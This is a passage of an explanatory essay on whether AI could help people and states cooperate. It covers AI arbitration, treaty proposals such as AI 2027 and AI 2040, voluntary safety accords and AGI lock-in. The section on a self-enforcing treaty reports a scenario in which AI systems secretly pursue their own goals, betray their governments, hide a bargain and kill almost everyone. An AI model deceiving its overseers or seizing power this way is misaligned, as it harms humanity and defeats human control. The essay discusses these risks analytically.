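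Both parties must agree to use the tool, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. Partly for this reason, it had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association, which has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, was already claiming cost savings of 35% to 45%, but these could not yet have come from completed awards.

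Familiarity may help AI-assisted cooperation spread. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Krier would predict this, but people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and the association has a commercial interest in the finding.

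Common standards for shopping agents have begun to appear too. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 partner organisations, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Under Google's standard, a shopper signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, so the seller and the bank can check it later. Companies choose whether to adopt these standards, and shoppers choose whether to use an agent. A purchase made by an agent binds the shopper like any other purchase, but the standards mainly help agents pay and provide no court to settle disputes.

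### Would a powerful party accept a ruling against it?

An AI arbitrator's success in small disputes is weak evidence that it will succeed in large ones. Suppose no court can force the factory's owner to obey the arbitrator, but a reputation for accepting its rulings is worth $50,000 to him. He will pay in twenty cases about broken windows that cost him $1,000 each, then ignore a ruling that requires him to run a filter for $60,000 a year. The tenants could not have predicted this from the first twenty cases, because an owner who meant to obey every ruling would have paid too.

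An arbitrator that needs both sides' consent may never face this test, since a party that expects to lose can refuse. The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts a decision from one party's documents. It hopes that trying the tool without risk will make people less sceptical. But a company that loses in the simulator may then refuse actual arbitration.

Consent given in advance raises a different problem. If a landlord who owned much of a town required AI arbitration in every lease, the practice would spread quickly. The rulings would bind him as well as his tenants, but he would have chosen the arbitrator.

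In ordinary commercial disputes, courts can force a powerful party to comply, and they have so far insisted on human judgment. In one Canadian case, a clinic claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. An AI system had made up every legal source in his award. The Quebec Superior Court considered a request to annul the award in its *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the court annulled it because the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision. He said he had written the reasoning himself and had only asked the AI tool for supporting sources.

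The health authority had won the arbitration, but the court made it start again with a new arbitrator. A powerful public body therefore did lose something valuable, but to a court whose authority did not come from AI. The judgment did not forbid arbitrators from using AI as an assistant. French law goes further in one respect by allowing only natural persons to serve as arbitrators.

Such rules protect people from careless decisions, but they also give the losing side something to dispute. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, from Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er expects some parties to argue that AI had too much influence on an award. A large company can afford to pursue this argument for longer than a small builder can.

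The association's next planned area, disputes between health insurers and the hospitals and doctors they pay, may provide a better test. An insurer might face the same question many times, and if it kept using the tool after losing millions, that would be much stronger evidence than any number of small building disputes. But Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the association considers the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. Many of the largest disputes involve both.

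Small cases could still make wider adoption easier later, because they create records, experienced staff and people who want the system to continue. England's Parliament could take advantage of James II's fall because it already had these. But small cases cannot create the crisis or the court that makes a powerful party give way.

### Is there enough time?

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, might compress a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, a one-year wait for a tool like Consult would matter as much as a ten-year wait does now.

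Useful tools often arrive long after people know how to build them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines reached the public only in late 2020, against COVID-19. If coordination tools are delayed in the same way, they may arrive after AGI and too late to prevent a catastrophe. Even a delay of a few months could matter, for example if AI companies needed a way to verify each other's safety commitments before building something dangerous.

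AI may shorten some of these delays by writing and testing the software, but it can do less about the others. The AI Arbitrator was ready for months while its owner waited for two parties to choose it, and a faster model would not have changed French law. Payment standards can spread more quickly because a few large companies can add them to services that millions of people already use.

The tools will probably also spread unevenly. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful actors to get better ones unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to share them. During a slow rollout, a large landlord might have an excellent AI delegate for years before his tenants had one.

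Delay could do the most harm between great powers. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes a deal before AI progress accelerates. One power eventually pulls ahead, and by then it is too late to negotiate, so the others get nothing. A power that expected to win might prefer to wait, so the best time for an agreement is while several powers still think they could lose.

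Ammann acknowledges that her path needs time. She assumes that AI will improve quickly but fairly continuously for at least a few more years, and that no person, organisation or AI system will dominate the rest. In her view, at least three companies take turns in the lead, and developers who publish their models keep catching up. But she expects some advances to speed up progress further, and thinks these could increasingly favour whoever is ahead. She writes that her plan might not help much if AI made a sudden leap soon.

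Krier's first steps would still work after such a leap, because neighbours could share a parking space no matter who had the best AI. The larger bargains he hopes for would be more at risk, because a company or government far ahead of everyone else would have little need to negotiate for their consent.

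## Could a cooperative order be imposed, and would it last?

The states that control the most advanced AI could perhaps force a cooperative order on everyone else, but by late 2026 they had agreed to little more than talks. An order could be imposed by one state pressing another into a deal, by leading powers agreeing on rules and binding everyone else to them, or by a government binding its own citizens. Any of these might be faster than waiting for trust to grow from small matters, such as office thermostats, to treaties. But the people affected could have little say at the start, and AI might make the rules very hard to change later.

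### Pressing a rival into a deal

Drexler thinks great powers race to arm themselves partly because they do not believe anything better is possible. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives two states, A and B, a choice between cooperating on defence and trying to dominate, with these results:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95 each | A gets -100, B gets 100 |
| A seeks domination | A gets 100, B gets -100 | Arms race: perhaps 100 or -100 for each |

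Drexler argues that well-informed states that were confident in each other would cooperate, for a payoff of 95 each. But by his numbers, a state gains 5 more by seeking domination while its rival cooperates. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating brings a certain -100, while an arms race offers some chance of winning. Each state therefore does best to seek domination, whatever it expects the other to do.

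The proposal depends on making betrayal fail. Drexler would have both sides build huge numbers of defensive weapons and use structured transparency to check that neither was preparing an attack. His figures, which value victory at 100, cooperation at 95 and defeat at −100, make betrayal fairly easy to deter. Suppose a failed betrayal returns both states to an arms race that each has an even chance of winning. The race is then worth 0 on average, so betrayal pays only if its chance of success is above 95%. But Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred land. If a leader valued victory at 200, the arms race would be worth 50, and betrayal would pay with any chance of success above 30%.

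If state A wants a deal and state B does not, A still has to persuade B to negotiate. Drexler borrows the distinction between warnings and threats from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, because it would fight anyway. A country that promises a nuclear strike if anyone attacks its ally is making a threat, and others may doubt that it would take such a risk. Drexler would have A rely mainly on warnings. A would explain that an uncontrolled arms race could destroy both countries, and that it will keep arming if B refuses a deal. He thinks this would be more believable and less provocative than a threat, though he accepts that governments will use threats as well.

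B may not see the difference, since, as Drexler observes, arming to deter an attack looks much like arming to win when nobody can judge the balance of power. He suggests that A can take it as a sign of hostile intent if B understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it. But B might refuse because it suspects that A's engineers know how to defeat the inspections. A would struggle to tell an honest doubter from an aggressor, and treating the doubter as an aggressor would speed up the arms race.

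His plan does give powerful groups inside each country a reason to accept it. Arms makers and intelligence agencies would get work building defences and checking compliance, whereas they might lose their business under ordinary disarmament. Similarly, Japan's lords were easier to remove because they kept an income.

### Plans kept ready for a crisis

Drexler does not expect leaders to be persuaded soon. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he proposes that analysts work out verification methods and possible steps towards a deal while official policy is still to compete. Leaders need not endorse this work, or even ask for it. If mounting dangers later discredit the existing policy, leaders will have an alternative ready.

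Japan's land reform after 1945 moved quickly partly because officials had wanted to help tenants since before the war, but they adopted a strong version only because the occupying power insisted on it.

Leaders in a crisis can equally adopt a worse plan. Armed forces employ far more people to prepare to win wars than to end arms races, and a frightened leader might choose whichever plan seems likely to bring victory. This is a reason to prepare a cooperative plan in as much detail as the military ones, with specific inspections and a timetable, because leaders will not have time to work these out during a crisis.

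### A treaty that enforces itself

If two leading powers did agree, they might build an AI system to hold them both to the deal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, describes how this could happen. It is intended as a forecast, not a recommendation.

In one of its two endings, the United States and China have built up large numbers of new weapons by 2029. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, which would pursue the flourishing of both countries. The two systems design the successor and its hardware together. Each country then swaps its old chips for new ones that run Consensus-1, while monitors check that the other is doing the same.

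Because the swap is gradual, neither side has to trust the other. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and both have replaced 30. A country that broke the deal now would control only its 70 old units, against the 30 new ones on its own territory, which enforce the treaty, and the other country's 100. Breaking the deal becomes less attractive with every chip replaced. Once most of a country's chips have been replaced, its own infrastructure would also search for any data centres it had hidden.

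This works less well between unequal powers. If one country starts with 200 units and the other with 100, the stronger one keeps the advantage until both have replaced a quarter of their chips. When both have replaced 20%, for example, it controls 160 units and faces 140. The weaker country might therefore insist that its rival start first.

The deal in this ending is a sham, because both AI systems have secretly developed their own goals and Consensus-1 is a compromise between those goals. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the American system is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government. The two systems divide most of the resources in space according to each side's strength, and the public treaty conceals this bargain. Other countries have no part in writing the treaty, and later join a world government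 that the United States plainly controls.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues think such a treaty will be possible once engineers can make a very advanced AI system reliably follow written instructions, because a treaty can serve as the instructions. Their two endings show that this has to come first, because leaders who could not tell whether their own AI system was loyal also could not tell whose interests the treaty served.

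### Two powers making rules for the rest

The same group later recommended a deal that people would control. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also known as Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 until 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

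Under the plan, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing power, but whichever did so would lose its own. To make this possible, China would put data centres in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. According to the plan, worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", but Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, among others, to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology.

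That bargaining would give some smaller countries influence. Advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so the two great powers would need help from both places, much as medieval rulers needed merchants. A country with nothing the powers needed would have to accept whatever they agreed on.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan does not say how the two powers would settle disagreements. In one of the plan's episodes, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that covers both countries. Under the plan, a practice would disappear worldwide if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thought it unsafe.

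The critic argues that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules try to do. Without one, each government would be accepting the definite danger that its rival could cripple its economy, in return for protection against a much less certain danger. The danger would also be harder to manage than under nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

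One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that fully open, case-by-case bargaining would still be better than an uncontrolled race. This is probably right if those are the only two options. But such an arrangement would leave raw power largely intact, and the two strongest states could use theirs with better information and less risk of accidental disaster.

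The critic also doubts that China would sign, since it might not expect to fall far behind. The author answered that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the losing side generally wants an agreement more.

### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

Real agreements were much weaker than these plans. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or assistance with biological weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would make the company fix any problems.

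Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and does not seem to cover the rest of the industry. Trump called it "morally binding". The day after the signing, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

On 3 December, officials met the companies again to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also aim to have its board committee review compliance by the end of January.

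Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the company still decides what happens if it hasn't, which is the problem James I's lenders faced. A real test would come if an auditor found a serious fault shortly before a profitable launch. The government has some power to compel companies under older laws. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has begun investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony.

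Companies have also called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company can accept evaluators on its own at modest cost. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to competitors, so Amodei's other two steps need agreement or compulsion.

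Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed after a summit in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, and it commits neither to any limits. Still, the channel could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who already meet could negotiate more quickly in a crisis.

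### Albania's AI minister

A government has more power over its own citizens than over a rival state. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as a minister. It had helped people obtain official documents online. Rama wanted it to take over decisions on public contracts and promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

Firms that wanted government work would have had to deal with Diella. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and protested loudly during Diella's video address to parliament. The president's decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician legally remained in charge. The government did not say at the time who would check Diella's decisions.

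That December, a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders. The allegations were about the officials rather than the software, but they illustrate the weakness of Rama's promise, since an official who can no longer choose the winner of a contract may still influence the system that does. The prosecutors' office had emerged from a 2016 reform of the courts that Albania adopted under strong European and American pressure. In this case, an older imposed institution with human staff did more to challenge suspected corruption than the new AI one.

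Albania's experiment with Diella is a poor test of AI-assisted cooperation because Diella was meant to make decisions rather than help people bargain. It is more useful as a warning about Krier's proposal that governments automate much of their own oversight. If they do, someone outside the government would need to be able to inspect the system and punish anyone who tampers with it.

Plan A would give governments far more control over their citizens. They could monitor almost all use of AI, including ordinary people's conversations with it. Its critic calculates that services guaranteed to keep no records could use the equivalent of at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services without that guarantee. If people relied on AI for business, politics and private advice, officials could learn a great deal about anyone who opposed them. One author replied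 that the plan would still work with much more private use. He also argued that the plan would let the public see more of how companies and governments trained their systems. That would help citizens notice abuses, but they would still need courts or elections to stop them.

### Is imposed cooperation still cooperation?

People can cooperate under rules they did not choose. A family that sells a lorry driver the right to use its street is making a voluntary deal, even though it never agreed to the law of contract. People living under an imposed order could therefore still cooperate in their daily dealings. Whether they have accepted the order itself depends on what alternatives they had.

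Schelling distinguishes warnings from threats. If B signs Drexler's deal after a warning, it is avoiding a danger that would exist anyway, whereas after a threat it is avoiding one that A created to make it sign, which is closer to extortion. B may be better off signing than refusing in either case, but signing after a warning is better evidence that B wanted the deal. The distinction is less clear if A's own weapons are a large part of the danger it is warning about.

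People can also accept an order after someone has imposed it. Japanese voters did not write their post-war constitution, but they lived under it for more than 75 years with the power to elect parties that would change it. Such acceptance is meaningful only if people can hear the case against the order and can reject the order. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems that design the treaty also advise the leaders who sign it. Public enthusiasm for such a treaty would be weak evidence of consent if those systems had also shaped what people knew about it.

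Staying under such an order is even weaker evidence of consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume compared the claim that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory to the claim that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A worldwide order would leave people even fewer places to go.

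But a right to leave can defeat the purpose of an agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a power could leave an AI treaty as easily, it might stay only until it was ready to win a race.

It is probably best to restrict the right to leave only where leaving would endanger others. A town could stop using AI delegates for planning disputes without threatening anyone, so a government would have little reason to forbid it. But a state that left an agreement on AI weapons could threaten everybody. Requiring longer notice, with inspections continuing until the notice period ends, would give the other members time to respond.

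### Why an AI-run order might last

In the past, bad social orders had weaknesses that eventually gave people a chance to change them. Dictators died and their successors wanted different things. Officials disobeyed, citizens rebelled and foreign armies invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these weaknesses. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

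To last, a cooperative order would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by storing several copies and restoring any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in a million. With nine, it is about 1 in 8 trillion. These figures assume that copies are corrupted independently, so the method would not correct a mistake that was in every copy from the start.

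The institution would also have to apply its goals to situations its founders never imagined. Human judges have given old laws new meanings, as English lawyers did with Magna Carta. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store AI systems that understood the founders' intentions and consult fresh copies of them in difficult cases. AI officials need not age or retire, and others could test them for changes in their goals.

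Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it enough force. If it used AI police and soldiers that reliably obeyed, mutiny would not be a concern. A treaty-enforcing system like Consensus-1 would nearly meet these conditions.

None of this depends on the goals being good. The same machinery could preserve a dictator's religious beliefs or a ban on weapons that might kill everyone. An order could instead make only a few rules permanent, for example against conquest and slavery, and let people change the rest. That would be much safer than making everything permanent, although somebody would still have to choose which rules to fix.

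One reason for doubt is that almost nobody has tested these claims. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of the idea, acknowledged in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it is still an argument about what future technology would allow. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would have to keep its risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million a year, and the record of human institutions provides little evidence about risks that small.

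Competition could also prevent lock-in. If several powers remained independent, each would have to keep adapting to the others or risk losing to them. Lock-in is therefore most plausible under a single order with no serious rivals, which a successful worldwide treaty would create. The argument for lock-in also assumes that engineers can make AI pursue the goals the order's founders intended. If they cannot, the founders' order may fail quickly, but an AI system with different goals might still make its own order last.

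People could try to keep an order open to change, for instance by requiring a new vote every twenty years. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as an attempt to spread the power that AI brings and keep the process reversible. But a commenter on the critique of Plan A argued that every such plan has a close alternative that leaves power with the governments and companies carrying it out, and that they would always prefer the alternative. Voters might prevent this if they made it an issue before the deal was signed, while politicians still needed their support.
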